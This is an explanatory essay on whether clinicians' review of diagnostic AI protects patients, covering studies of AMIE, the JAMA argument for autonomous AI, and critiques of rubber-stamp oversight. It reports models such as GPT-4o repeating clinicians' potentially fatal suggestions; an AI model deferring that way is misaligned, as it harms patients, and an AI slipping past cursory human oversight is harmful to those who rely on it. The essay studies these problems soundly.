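An AI's second opinion is less useful if the AI has already seen the clinician's diagnosis. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently, even when the clinician's answers were already in the conversation. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did.

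Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how this influence affects accuracy. They gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. When an expert's list of diagnoses included the correct one, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. This gain is partly trivial, since a model could copy the answer. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often.

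The models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Models can therefore largely avoid this weakness, but a hospital would have to test for it in the model it uses.

This influence makes review less effective, possibly without the doctor noticing. If a doctor wrongly settles on migraine and tells the AI, the AI lists migraine first and the doctor feels reassured. The model is then more likely to be wrong in the cases where this doctor is least likely to correct it.

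Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy. Running the model 20 times and keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. A simpler precaution is to have the clinician and the AI each record a diagnosis before either sees the other's. This takes more time, but it also protects the clinician from anchoring on the AI's diagnosis.

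### Reserving the diagnosis for a physician

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), the conversational system AMIE interviewed 100 urgent care patients up to five days before they saw a clinician, who made the diagnosis. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis.

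AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. Its first choice was correct for 56%. The list is good enough to help a clinician prepare, but the first choice is not reliable enough to act on alone.

Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses about equally, even though AMIE had only a text conversation and the clinicians could examine patients they saw in person. But the clinicians could read AMIE's list first, so their diagnoses were not necessarily independent of it. The reviewers rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

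The physicians who watched the 100 conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, but that sample is too small to rule out rare dangers. One of them had to correct AMIE's output, which described a past operation as upcoming.

A later safeguard, having the clinician read AMIE's transcript or summary, was less dependable. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned after the appointments, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. For a history-taking tool, this wastes useful information, but if the clinician were supposed to check the AI's decision, the decision would go unchecked.

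Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a design that makes the physician's approval a condition for giving the patient any advice:

1. AMIE interviews the patient. A second program checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient.
2. AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
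3. A physician reads the note and the transcript, and can edit the note and the message.
4. The physician either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors, this arrangement led to better final decisions than having other clinicians interview the patients under the same restrictions. Those clinicians were not used to interviewing patients without giving advice, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them.

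The physician's signature ensures that someone is accountable, but the physician may not have made an independent diagnosis. By the time the physician receives the case, AMIE has chosen the questions, summarised the answers and proposed a diagnosis. A physician who never sees the patient also has little information that AMIE lacks. To preserve independent judgement, the interface could hide AMIE's proposal until the physician has entered a diagnosis.

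### The case for removing the physician

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three colleagues published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA* in August 2026. They expect AI alone to provide better care than physicians using AI in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.

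Two of the four have a stake in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics. These ties are a reason to check their evidence, which comes mostly from other people's studies.

Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this partly to loss of skill and partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

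To improve on software that is wrong only 2% of the time, a clinician must correct a share of its errors (c) more than 49 times as large as the share of its correct answers they wrongly change (w), and few people are that selective about when to disagree.

But the evidence is weaker for patients than for test cases. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations. They also point to chess, where programs alone have surpassed the best teams of people and programs. In chess, though, the person and the program both see the whole board, whereas a physician may know things that are not in the record.

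If advisory AI erodes physicians' ability to diagnose, autonomous AI would presumably erode it faster, because they would stop diagnosing altogether. Physicians at a hospital that relied on autonomous AI would then be less able to take over when the software failed.

### Replies from Ranji and the AMA

Sumant Ranji, a physician who also worked on Wu and colleagues' study, objects to how researchers measure success. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that many past efforts to improve healthcare quality produced better processes that did not lead to better care. He cites the randomised trial in Kenya, where AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

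This is a good objection to inferring patients' outcomes from scores on written cases, but it applies equally to claims that physicians with AI provide the best care. The Kenyan trial can't show whether AI alone or clinicians with AI provide better care, because it had no group treated by AI alone and every officer was free to ignore the advice. A direct test would compare patients' outcomes under AI alone, physicians alone and both together.

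Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency physicians overlooked many high-risk heart patients. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but their preference doesn't establish whether a physician or a model would diagnose them more accurately.

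Whyte also questions whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA's August 2026 framework lists human connection and clinical judgement among physicians' lasting responsibilities. These are reasons for patients to have a physician, and could remain so even if software made some diagnoses alone. A physician might explain a result and help the patient choose a treatment without having the power to overturn the result.

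### Whether review protects patients

*Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), also criticizes clinician review, but without arguing for less oversight. It describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and could be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

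The doctor in this example may have the right answer and still not use it, because agreeing with the machine is easier and legally safer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that regulators have made clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't see, even though clinicians already have too little time for their patients. This shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

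The *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) likewise argues that time pressure and automation bias often reduce review to cursory approval. The clinicians who never read AMIE's output illustrate the problem, although they were not required to approve it.

MASAI shows that review can work under better conditions, since reading images is a radiologist's main job and the software reduced the workload. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A family doctor with 40 AI-written notes to approve before lunch would have the authority to challenge them but not the time to assess them.

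If a hospital cannot provide these conditions, it should not count the clinician's approval as a safeguard. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a longer-term proposal to evaluate such systems as independent tools that may have to work with little clinical supervision. Assuming little supervision seems safer even for software that officially only advises, because some clinicians will accept whatever it suggests.

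### What each side assumes

No one in this debate gives values for c and w, but their arguments imply very different ones. The table uses illustrative values for each position and shows the change in correct answers per 1,000 patients when a clinician reviews the output.

| Position | c | w | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AMA: physicians catch errors and seldom add their own | 60% | 2% | +42 | −8 |
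| Emanuel and colleagues: physicians reject too much good advice | 40% | 10% | −50 | −90 |
| *The BMJ* article: rushed clinicians approve almost everything | 5% | 0.5% | About 0 | −4 |

The last two positions both hold that review fails, but they describe different failures. Clinicians who approve everything don't change the software's accuracy, but they make it look safer than it is. They lower its accuracy only if they disagree with it and are usually wrong when they do. The radiologists who accepted nearly every flagged clot and those who rejected half of them may therefore need opposite remedies.

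The first row also shows that even skilled reviewers can reduce the number of correct answers if the software is accurate enough. When the software is wrong 2% of the time, they correct 12 errors and introduce about 20. Their review might still do more good than harm if, for example, the 12 are missed heart attacks and the 20 are unnecessary blood tests.

A clinic can have clinicians review the AI's diagnoses for some patients and not others. In the study of 1,094 primary care encounters, the AI disagreed with the clinician in 13.0% of cases when its confidence was low and 3.7% when it was high. Suppose that the AI was wrong in all of these cases, and that in both groups a reviewing clinician would correct 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct answers. Per 1,000 patients in each group, review would add a net 8 or so correct answers in the low-confidence group and remove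 about 33 in the high-confidence group. The clinic would do better to have clinicians review the low-confidence group, as long as they also checked a random sample of the high-confidence group for mistakes.
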